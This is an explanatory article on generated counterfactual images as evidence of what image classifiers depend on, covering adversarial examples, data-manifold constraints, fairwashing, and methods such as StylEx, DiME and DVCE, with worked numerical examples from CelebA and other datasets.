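# Generated counterfactual images as evidence of what an image classifier depends on

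## Counterfactual images and the causal claims made from them

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures, such as "blond" or "not blond". A counterfactual image is a version of a picture edited so that the classifier returns a different label. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labelled a face "blond" can make such an edit and see what changed. Darker hair would be reassuring, but if the edit added a beard and left the hair as it was, the classifier may depend on something its developers never intended.

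Researchers usually make these edits with generative models, programs that produce synthetic photographs. They disagree about how much the resulting pictures prove. The pictures are easy to read but may mislead, because the most noticeable difference between the original and the edited image need not be the one that changed the classifier's output.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers. The classifier is a fixed function that turns these numbers into a score for each label, and its output is the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score $f(x)$ for an image $x$ is enough, where a score above zero means "blond" and one below zero means "not blond". The images that score exactly zero form the decision boundary.

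Developers train this function on labelled pictures, adjusting millions of internal weights until its scores fit the labels. Training does not specify which attributes the function should respond to. An attribute is any feature of the scene that people can name, such as hair colour or background. As a result, the function often relies on shortcuts, which are attributes that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. It also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token in the X-ray, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each one. Test pictures from the same hospitals contain the same tokens, so high test accuracy does not expose the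 problem.

### From loan decisions to pictures

Counterfactual explanations did not start with images. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their standard case is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant needs no account of the program's insides, and the authors deliberately did without a causal model of the world. To find such a statement, they search for an input $x'$ that minimises

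$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the output the applicant would like and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the real input $x$. Raising $\lambda$ puts more weight on reaching the output, and the search raises it until the output is close enough.

In one of their own tests, they trained a small network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned race values of 0.3 and −0.4. These are close to the original values and give the desired output, but no student could have them. In a table with three columns, this is easy to fix by allowing only 0 or 1 for race, but no one knows how to write the equivalent rule for an image with 49,152 pixel values.

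With images, the same search tends to produce an adversarial example, an image altered in ways that people do not notice or find meaningless but that change the classifier's answer. One standard method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the score towards the other label, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. Wachter and colleagues called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) formalizes the equivalence. Both procedures look for the closest input that the classifier puts in another class, so the result depends on how closeness is defined. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images sit slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close to the original.

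### The usual formulation

That requirement is now part of the definition. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write it like this, for an original $x$ with a positive score:

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

The counterfactual is the image closest to the original among all images $\tilde{x}$ that change the classifier's answer and lie on the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) calls these three criteria by their common names, proximity, validity and plausibility.

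The choice of distance $d$ affects the result. A sum of squared differences favours many small changes spread over the whole input, while a sum of absolute differences favours a few larger ones, which people find easier to describe. The condition $f(\tilde{x}) < 0$ requires only that the edit cross the decision boundary.

Nearly every possible array of pixels looks like static. Photographs of faces occupy a very small region of all those arrays. The data manifold is this region, near which the training images lie. *LeapFactual* (2025) illustrates it with a curve on a flat sheet, with handwritten 8s and 6s placed along it. Moving along the curve leads to another digit, but moving off it leads to something no one would write by hand. Images on the curve are on-manifold, and the rest are off-manifold.

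Nobody has an equation for $\mathcal{M}$ either, so researchers use a generator in its place, which is a model trained to produce images like those in a dataset. They mostly use four kinds of generator.

A GAN (generative adversarial network) consists of two networks trained against each other. The first learns to turn random numbers into images that the second cannot tell from real ones, while the second learns to tell them apart. The images can be very sharp, but Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues note in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that training is unstable and may leave the first network producing only part of the variety in the data.

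An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. Changing the code before decoding it gives an altered image. The widely used variational version tends to produce blurry images.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Their developers add random noise to training images step by step until only noise remains, and train a network to undo the steps. To edit a photograph, one adds some noise to it, then steers the noise removal towards the other label.

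A flow model also turns noise into images, but its path has no randomness, so one can also follow it backwards from a photograph to noise. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) describes a type in which each point on the path mixes a share $1-t$ of the image with a share $t$ of noise at time $t$.

All four learn the manifold from examples, and with it they learn which attributes go together.

### Three claims from one pair of images

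Suppose the search succeeds, and the classifier labels the original image "blond" and the edited image "not blond". People draw at least three different conclusions from such a pair, and easily move from one to another.

The pair claim is that the classifier gives these two images different labels. Anyone can check it by running the classifier on both. Its truth doesn't depend on where the second image came from or whether it looks like a photograph. The claim is also causal in a thin sense. The classifier is a fixed function and only its input changed, so the difference in pixels, taken as a whole, changed the label. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, build on this by treating pixels as causes and the label as their effect. If a small, harmless-looking change turns a "healthy" scan into a "diseased" one, they count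 that as a finding about the classifier, whether or not a doctor would find the image believable. But the pair claim is equally true of every adversarial example, and it doesn't settle how to describe the difference between the two images.

The attribute claim is that a difference in one named attribute changed the classifier's answer. It requires that people can recognise the attribute in the edit and that the rest of the edit did not change the answer. The usual obstacle is entanglement, the tendency of an edit aimed at one attribute to change others too. *FlowCF* (2026) shows an example in which an older method, used to flip a classifier for "male", turned a blond person's hair black. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows images of women in which an edit meant to change "young" to "old" put dark patches on their chins. The paper attributes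 this to the training data, in which beards and age are correlated among men.

The population claim is that the classifier relies on the attribute across real images. One pair of images cannot support this claim, however clean the edit. It requires many images, representative of those the classifier will be used on, and a count of how often the attribute matters. Wachter and colleagues thought that large-scale statistics would uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. They also pointed out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law-school test, the search changed the race of the black students but never that of the white students, even though the same network had scored them all.

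### The blond classifier

Bender and colleagues, in the paper that introduced their "smooth counterfactual explorer", use a hair-colour classifier to illustrate the problem. The classifier stops predicting "blond" when an edit darkens the hair, but also when an edit adds a beard. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, would call the first a "true" counterfactual, because it changes what the label describes, and the second a "false" one. These names are a little unfortunate, because auditors hope to find the false counterfactuals.

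The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity pictures with 40 yes-or-no labels each. *ExMap* (2024) gives the counts for the training portion:

| | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 24% |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 2% |

In this collection, then, a beard is a very good sign that someone is not blond.

Both edits pass the pair claim. The classifier says "blond" before and "not blond" after, and that settles it.

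For the darkened hair, the attribute claim looks fairly safe, though one would want to check that the eyebrows and skin tone did not change. The claim about the beard is harder to establish because the generator's training photographs include very few people with both blond hair and a beard. When it adds a beard, it may therefore also darken the hair too slightly for anyone to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original image scores +2.0, and that the beard and the darker hair each lower the score by 1.2. Together they bring it to −0.4 and flip the classifier's answer, although neither would have flipped it alone. Anyone comparing the original with the edited image would attribute the flip to the beard. Checking this requires running the classifier on two more images, one with the beard and the original hair, and one with the darker hair and no beard.

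An edited attribute may also combine several simpler cues. Delzer and Bender observe that "male", in these photographs, combines cues such as beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup. An edit that adds a beard and squares the jaw therefore tests the effect of looking male, not the effect of having a beard.

Real, unedited photographs provide evidence for the population claim. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on CelebA hair colour and split the test pictures into four groups by hair colour and sex. It was right 94.8% of the time on average and 41.1% of the time on its worst group. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) attributes this sort of failure on blond men to reliance on gender. So classifiers trained this way seem to depend on something that goes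 with being male. We can't tell from these figures whether it is the beard, since the blond men include clean-shaven ones. A direct test would add beards to pictures of many blond men, leave their hair unchanged and count how often the classifier's prediction changes.

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) made counterfactuals for a blond classifier on 1,024 test images and recorded how a separate "male" classifier responded. On average, the male score changed by −0.052 for each unit of change in the blond score, so it rises by about 0.03 when the blond score falls by 0.6. That is far smaller than the gap on real photographs. The two teams tested different networks, so the results do not strictly conflict, and an average can hide a strong dependence in a few images. Cohen and colleagues also warn that counterfactuals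 will not reveal a classifier's dependence on a feature that the generator cannot easily alter. Correlation in the data is not enough to establish dependence either. They found that "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the CelebA labels, but edits made for one classifier hardly changed the other's score.

Researchers have taken four positions on how to get beyond the pair claim. Most who build these methods hold that edits must stay on the data manifold, because a search that leaves it produces adversarial examples that nobody can interpret. Kelly and colleagues reply that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. They think an audit should take its edits from the classifier's own evidence and should not require realism. Others think that nobody can isolate an attribute without a structural causal model, a set of equations that define each attribute and the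 image in terms of their causes. A fourth group treats edited images as experimental stimuli and uses controls, human checks and statistics to justify trusting them.

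## The argument for requiring realistic images

When nothing keeps edits on the data manifold, a search can change a classifier's label without changing the feature that the label describes. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) trained a blond-hair classifier on CelebA and took a photograph that it labelled "not blond". They repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the "blond" score fastest, and stopped when the classifier was 99% confident that the person was blond. The person in the resulting picture has the same hair as before, and the difference between the two pictures looks like faint static.

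Static contains no attribute that anybody could name, so these pictures cannot support an attribute claim.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

One could call the static picture a bad explanation, or deny that it is an explanation at all. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out conditions under which popular methods for the two purposes are equivalent, and bounded how far apart their results can be otherwise. Freiesleben (2022), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that one search can produce two different kinds of object. Take a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a distance $d$:

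- A counterfactual $c$ has $f(c) \neq f(x)$, and no image with a different answer is closer to $x$.
- An adversarial example $a$ has $f(a) \neq f(x)$ and $d(a,x) < \epsilon$, and $f(a)$ is not the true label of $a$.

An adversarial example has to be misclassified, but it only has to be within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original image, chosen to suit the attacker's purposes, whereas a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible and may be classified rightly or wrongly.

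Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples using an imaginary digit classifier that never errs. Starting from a 3, a search could still find the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, which would be a real 9 that looks a lot like that 3. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified. *Semantics and explanation* had attributed the whole difference to whether people can interpret the features that changed.

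Freiesleben argues that a search through pixels mostly turns up mistakes because training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart within it. The classifier has only a few labels to assign to everything in between. The nearest image with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such images. A better distance measure may not help, because adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, and a distance that matched human judgement would also rate them as close.

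This supports keeping the search near the data, but a realistic image can still be an adversarial example. Suppose someone adds a beard to a picture of a blond man and the classifier switches to "not blond". If the edit is small enough, the new picture is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, since the man is still blond, but it may also be a realistic counterfactual. Freiesleben accepts this overlap and expects misclassified counterfactuals to be useful for detecting bugs. Checking the classifier's answer against the true label therefore shows whether it made a mistake, but deciding whether a person can interpret the edit requires a separate criterion.

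### What training leaves undetermined

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give a reason to distrust off-manifold directions that has nothing to do with readability. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants by

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$$

with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, so that being a man is worth 1.8 points. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing a single decision, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Anyone who inspects them will conclude that gender hardly matters.

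The trick also defeats an unconstrained counterfactual search. Lowering a woman's taxes by 0.0018 without changing her income gives her the 1.8 points that a man gets, but no such applicant exists. If the search has to keep taxes at 0.4 times income, raising her score by 1.8 takes either a change of gender or 18 more units of income, which makes the discrimination visible again.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. For any classifier whose gradient is bounded, another gives the same output everywhere on the data manifold but has almost any chosen gradient. (The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each pixel value rises.) After rescaling, the mean squared error between the gradient and the chosen target is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the manifold and $D$ is the number of pixel values. If photographs of faces varied in 100 independent ways (an invented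 figure) and had 49,152 pixel values, the error would be at most about 0.002. No one can tell the two classifiers apart from their outputs on training and test images, because training fixes the classifier's behaviour only along the manifold.

The argument extends to users, who want to know what the classifier will do with the photographs it will receive. Two classifiers that agree on all of those photographs are interchangeable in use, so an explanation that differs between them describes something that never affects a decision. I think this is the best part of the case, but it depends on the manifold containing every image the classifier will receive. A collection of X-rays from a few hospitals doesn't contain the X-rays of the next hospital, and an attacker can deliberately make images outside the manifold.

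### Searching through the generator

Dombrowski and colleagues keep the search near the data by changing the generator's input instead of the pixels. A generator $g$ turns a code $z$ (a list of numbers) into an image $x = g(z)$. They find the code of the original photograph, change it in small steps that raise the target score, and decode the result.

A search through pixels moves the image by $\lambda \nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the pixel gradient and $\lambda$ a small step size. To search through codes, one needs the derivative of the generator, $J$, a table of how fast each pixel changes as each number in the code changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top \nabla f$, so the code moves by $\lambda J^\top \nabla f$. Decoding turns this into a movement of the image, which multiplies it by $J$ once more. For small steps, the image therefore moves by about

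$$\lambda\, J J^\top \nabla f$$

and the factor $JJ^\top$ is the only difference between the two searches.

The effect of this factor follows from the singular value decomposition $J = U \Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are directions in which the image can change. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$, which is how far the image moves in that direction when the code moves by one unit. Since $JJ^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$, the search multiplies the pixel gradient's component along each direction by $\sigma^2$.

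Suppose an image can change in two directions. Its hair can become lighter, which the generator produces readily ($\sigma = 1$), or it can gain static, which the generator hardly ever produces ($\sigma = 0.01$). If the pixel gradient is $(0.1, 10)$, the classifier is a hundred times as sensitive to static as to hair. A step through pixels follows this gradient and adds mostly static, while a step through codes follows $(1^2 \times 0.1,\; 0.01^2 \times 10) = (0.1, 0.001)$ and mostly lightens the hair.

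The static is still there, however. To first order, each direction raises the score by its gradient times its step, or $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ for the hair and $10 \times 0.001 = 0.01$ for the static. Half of the rise therefore comes from the static, even though its step is a hundred times smaller than the visible change to the hair. This is one way an adversarial change can remain despite the constraint.

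### What the theorems assume

The singular values are small off the manifold because training discourages the generator from producing images unlike the data. Developers usually draw codes from a bell curve of fixed width. If real images form a thin layer of thickness $\delta$, and ordinary changes in the code moved images much further than $\delta$ out of that layer, the generator would often produce such images.

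Dombrowski and colleagues prove this for flow models. They assume that the data lie within a layer of thickness $\delta$ around a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. They also assume that the flow is invertible and trained well enough that its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, is below some $\epsilon < 1$. Then the factor $\sigma^2$ for each direction out of the surface goes to zero as $\delta$ does. GANs and autoencoders need stronger assumptions because they are not exactly invertible. They must be able to produce every image on the surface, and their outputs must extend beyond the data in every direction out of the surface in which they can move.

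These results describe the limit in which the data have no thickness, but real data have some. They don't bound how far a particular edited photograph strays from the data, and a steep enough gradient can offset a small $\sigma^2$, as in the example above. The condition on the flow also allows up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its images to fall outside the data.

The method does very well in a toy case where the manifold is known. Dombrowski and colleagues placed data on a helix in three-dimensional space and trained a classifier to separate its upper half from its lower half. They then ran 1,000 successful searches through the input space and 1,000 through the flow's codes. The median distance from the helix was 2.34 for the input-space searches and 0.01 for the searches through the codes.

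With photographs, they had to rely on indirect checks. They trained a second, simpler classifier for blond hair and found that it agreed with the target label significantly more often on edits made through the flow than on adversarial images. This is good evidence that the edits are not noise peculiar to one network, but weaker evidence that the edits changed only the hair, since a second classifier trained on the same photographs may have learned the same shortcuts.

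Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, found a simple case in which the flow fails. They scattered points over a wavy sheet, cut a hole in the middle, and trained a flow on the rest. The flow represented the hole poorly, and its counterfactual paths ran straight through it. Suppressing movement out of the sheet doesn't help, because the hole lies within the sheet. Instead, they penalize steps through regions where the generator had little training data. A flow trained on CelebA may have a similar problem with bearded blond men, because the dataset contains few of them.

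Larger generators can also produce distorted images. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, applied the same plain search to animal photographs with StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces high-resolution images. The search changed the classifier's answer in 92% of attempts, but some of their examples had misaligned eyes or other distortions. They attribute the distortions to the assumption that equal steps in the code produce equal changes in the image. Their alternative method measures change using the internal features of a network trained to resist adversarial noise. It scored 9.1 on a measure of the gap between edited and real images, compared with 46.7 for the plain search (lower is better). That measure also uses noise-resistant features, so it may favour their method somewhat.

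### A test on a known manifold

The claim that on-manifold changes are the readable ones can be tested without a counterfactual method. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* using attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer. The simplest such map is the pixel gradient. They hypothesize that a map is more structured and explanatory the more it lies in the tangent space, the set of directions in which an image can change slightly and still look natural.

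Nobody knows the tangent space of real photographs, so they made a dataset for which they did. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used it to generate new digits of 1,024 pixels each from codes of only 10 numbers. The decoder's derivative then gives the tangent space at every image. On these digits they trained a network that was right more than 99% of the time, and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert \text{part of the map in the tangent space} \rVert}{\lVert \text{whole map} \rVert}$$

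for several kinds of map. A random map scores about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. The raw gradient averaged 0.31, and a map that multiplies the gradient by the image averaged 0.40.

The square of 0.31 is just under 0.1, so on a typical digit about nine tenths of the gradient's squared length lies in directions off the manifold, even though the network hardly ever errs. The gradient's alignment with the manifold rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier can have zero test error while its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold on almost half of the data, so high accuracy doesn't ensure that a pixel search will stay near the manifold.

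Training against adversarial examples raised the average to 0.68. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation by proving that gradients lie along the manifold if and only if the model is robust to changes off it. But retraining produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to audit the existing one.

Bordt and colleagues then showed pairs of maps to people who did not know the hypothesis. In 600 comparisons between the part of a map inside the tangent space and the part outside it, participants called the inside part more structured 580 times and the outside part never. This result was close to guaranteed, because anything inside the tangent space is a combination of changes that the decoder can produce. In a fairer comparison, participants saw two complete maps of the same image and preferred the better-aligned one by 315 to 143.

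### From readable edits to causes

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "people can read this edit" to "this edit shows what the classifier depends on". Bordt and colleagues recognize this problem for attribution maps, since a map drawn at random from the tangent space also looks structured but has no connection to the classifier. They conclude that alignment with the manifold is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

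A counterfactual search does use the classifier, so its edits are not random, but the generator also shapes them. Imagine a classifier that responds to beards and ignores hair colour. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$, with the beard first and dark hair second. Suppose that the two usually go together in the training photographs, so that the generator changes both at once with $\sigma = 1$ and trades one for the other with $\sigma = 0.1$. Then

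$$JJ^\top \nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495 \\ 0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 \\ 0.495 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit darkens the hair almost as much as it adds a beard, although hair colour has no effect on this classifier. The resulting face may be realistic, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that the darker hair changed the classifier's output.

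Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square, and a classifier that classifies by size. They argue that a counterfactual would expose this by showing a larger square. But the dataset contains no large squares. A search that stayed strictly on the data manifold would have to turn the small square into a large circle, and the result would not show whether size or shape had mattered.

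Their search also has no penalty for distance and continues until the classifier is confident. Freiesleben warns about alternatives that are close but not the closest. If a rejected applicant sees an accepted application that differs in both salary and gender, gender will look like a cause even when the model ignores it.

Realistic edits can also miss features the classifier depends on. The factor $\sigma^2$ shrinks anything the generator rarely produces, including both static and real but uncommon attributes such as facial tattoos. A classifier could therefore depend heavily on tattoos without one ever appearing in its counterfactuals.

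## How generative methods produce realistic counterfactuals

Some researchers train the generator with the classifier attached, so that it learns to draw the features the classifier responds to rather than leaving them out. Others train it on images alone and use the classifier only when they edit a picture.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) does this with ready-made generators, searching through codes much as Dombrowski and colleagues do. The method is easy to apply to a new classifier because the generator does not need retraining.

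### GANs trained with the classifier

Progressive exaggeration (2019) was an early method that included the classifier in the generator's training. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) adapted it to chest X-rays in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*. They train a function that takes an image $x$ and a desired score $c$ between 0 and 1, and returns an edited image $x_c$ that should receive that score from the classifier. Lowering $c$ from 1 to 0 for an X-ray with fluid around the lungs produces a series of images in which the signs of fluid gradually disappear.

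Inside this function, an encoder compresses the image into a code, and a GAN turns the code and $c$ into a new image. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{GAN}} L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}}$$

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ comes from the GAN's second network, the discriminator, which checks whether the edited image looks real and suits the score $c$. $L_f$ measures the difference between $c$ and the score the classifier gives the edited image. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is low only if the function returns the original image when $c$ is set to the original score, whether it starts from the original or from an edited version. $L_{\text{rec}}$ also penalises changes to the anatomy and to objects such as pacemakers, which additional networks locate.

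The classifier's scores influence the generator directly through $L_f$ and indirectly through the discriminator, which learns from real X-rays what images with each score look like. The discriminator can therefore lead the generator to change attributes that the classifier ignores. Suppose that patients with high fluid scores are usually lying down when the X-ray is taken, and that posture has no effect on the classifier. Making a patient look as if they were lying down still brings the image closer to real images with high scores, so $L_{\text{GAN}}$ rewards the change and only $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalizes it.

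Singla and colleagues asked 12 radiology residents to compare these progressive images with a heatmap, with no explanation, and with images from CycleGAN, which converts between normal and abnormal X-rays without using the classifier. Only the progressive images significantly improved the residents' understanding of the classifier's decision over no explanation. This gives some support for involving the classifier, though the residents could not tell which of the visible changes were needed to alter its decision.

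Progressive exaggeration changes all the relevant attributes at once. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, a system designed to change them one at a time. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, which converts its code into a long list of numbers called style coordinates before generating the image. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute, such as whether a mouth is open.

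StylEx trains an encoder and a StyleGAN2 together to reconstruct photographs. The generator receives the encoder's code and also the classifier's output for the photograph. The loss includes the usual GAN terms, a term for how far the reconstruction $x'$ is from the photograph $x$, and

$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\left[\,C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\,\right]$$

where $C$ is the classifier's output and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This last term penalises a reconstruction that the classifier scores differently from the original, so the generator cannot leave out small details that matter to the classifier.

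Once training ends, a procedure called AttFind looks for the coordinates that affect the classifier most. To explain the label "cat", it starts from images that the classifier does not label "cat" and proceeds as follows:

1. It raises and lowers every coordinate in every image, one at a time, and records how much the "cat" score changes.
2. It averages these changes over the images, and discards any coordinate for which raising and lowering both increase the score.
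3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. It removes the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

Each new attribute that StylEx selects has to account for images that the earlier ones did not explain. For a single photograph, StylEx can list the attributes that most affect the classifier's score, or add changes one by one until the label flips.

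Lang and colleagues then changed up to ten of the top attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the label flipped. They repeated the test with a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier:

| Classifier | Flipped, trained with classifier | Flipped, trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% |
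| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

Including the classifier in the generator's training made almost no difference for faces. For retinas, however, the generator trained without the classifier produced only images that the classifier labelled "healthy". A generator can therefore produce convincing images of retinas that omit the disease the classifier was built to detect.

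In the first part of the user study, participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right half the time. With StylEx, participants were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. With an older method of selecting coordinates, the figures were 78%, 85%, 65% and 91%, respectively. In the second part, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier, and for every StylEx attribute but one, all the descriptions had a word in common.

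People can recognise and name what a StylEx coordinate changes, but this doesn't show that the classifier depends on the attribute they name. If the coordinate for glasses also deepened the wrinkles around the eyes, participants asked for the most prominent change would still write "glasses". AttFind measures the effect of the whole coordinate on the classifier. The training loss doesn't require each coordinate to change only one attribute, so StylEx depends on whatever separation StyleGAN2 provides.

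### Guiding a diffusion model

Training a GAN for every classifier is slow, and diffusion models made it unnecessary. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which uses one diffusion model trained on unlabelled images. DiME uses the classifier only when editing an image, through a technique called classifier guidance.

When a diffusion model removes noise from a noisy image $z$, it moves $z$ towards images that are more probable in its training data. Bayes' rule tells us how to move it towards probable images with a chosen label $y$ instead. As Oueslati and colleagues write it,

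$$\nabla \log p(z \mid y) = \nabla \log p(z) + \nabla \log p(y \mid z)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and the classifier supplies the second. However, most classifiers are trained only on clean images, so their output on a noisy one means little. DiME therefore removes all the noise from a copy of the image at every step and runs the classifier on that clean copy.

DiME adds noise to the photograph up to step 60 of the 200 between a clean image and pure noise. This removes fine detail but keeps the general layout, and the generator redraws what was lost. Starting from a higher step allows larger changes but leaves more of the picture to the generator.

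### One guided step

Take a photograph $x$ of a blond woman and the target label "not blond". At noise level $t$, the noisy image is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. The numbers below are invented and follow a single pixel in her hair, at a level where $\sqrt{\alpha_t} = 0.8$ and $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t} = 0.6$. If the pixel's brightness is 0.60 and its noise is −0.50, its noisy value is $0.8 \times 0.60 - 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.18$.

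1. The diffusion model predicts the pixel's value at the next, slightly less noisy level. It gives a mean $\mu = 0.20$ and a variance $\Sigma = 0.01$.
2. DiME denoises a copy of the whole image completely, without guidance, and runs the classifier on the result.
3. It calculates a loss $L$, which adds a penalty for not having the target label to a penalty for looking different from the original photograph. Suppose that brightening this pixel in the clean copy raises the loss at a rate of 4.
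4. It divides this rate by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to get the rate for the noisy pixel, $4/0.8 = 5$. An exact conversion would have to go back through every denoising step, which takes too much memory.
5. It shifts the predicted mean against the loss, to $0.20 - 0.01 \times 5 = 0.15$, and draws the new value at random from a bell curve around that mean. The standard deviation is 0.1, so a draw of 0.7 standard deviations above the mean gives 0.22.

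The general rule for the last step is

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

If the classifier still gives the finished image its old label, DiME starts again with more weight on the classifier. Oueslati and colleagues count about 1,800 passes through the diffusion model for a single image, because each of the 60 steps requires its own complete denoising.

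In this step, the loss moved the pixel by 0.05 and random noise moved it by 0.07. Over many steps, the loss can keep pushing in the same direction while the random changes partly cancel, so the hair gets darker. But the diffusion model also adapts the rest of the picture at every step. Once the hair is darker, the model may darken the eyebrows too, even if the classifier's gradient there is zero, because dark hair and dark eyebrows tend to occur together in its training data. It also redraws everything the noise erased, such as skin texture or an earring. The penalty for differing from the original image limits these changes but doesn't rule them out.

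### Gradients from a second classifier

DiME worked on faces with yes-or-no labels. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, extended guidance to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their method, DVCE, starts halfway to pure noise, at step 100 of 200, and replaces the complete denoising with an estimate from a single pass. The model predicts the noise in the image, and DVCE subtracts it:

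$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

If the predicted noise for the hair pixel were −0.45, the estimate of its clean value would be $(0.18 + 0.27)/0.8 \approx 0.56$. DVCE also rescales the classifier's gradient and the gradient of the distance from the original to the same length before weighting them. This lets one pair of weights work for different images and classifiers, whereas an earlier method needed new settings for each image.

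However, guidance failed with ordinary classifiers. Augustin and colleagues tried to turn an image of a ladybug into one of a weevil, another kind of beetle. The classifier gave "weevil" 99% confidence, but the image had hardly changed. Guidance put some of the adversarial pattern back at every step, so denoising did not remove it.

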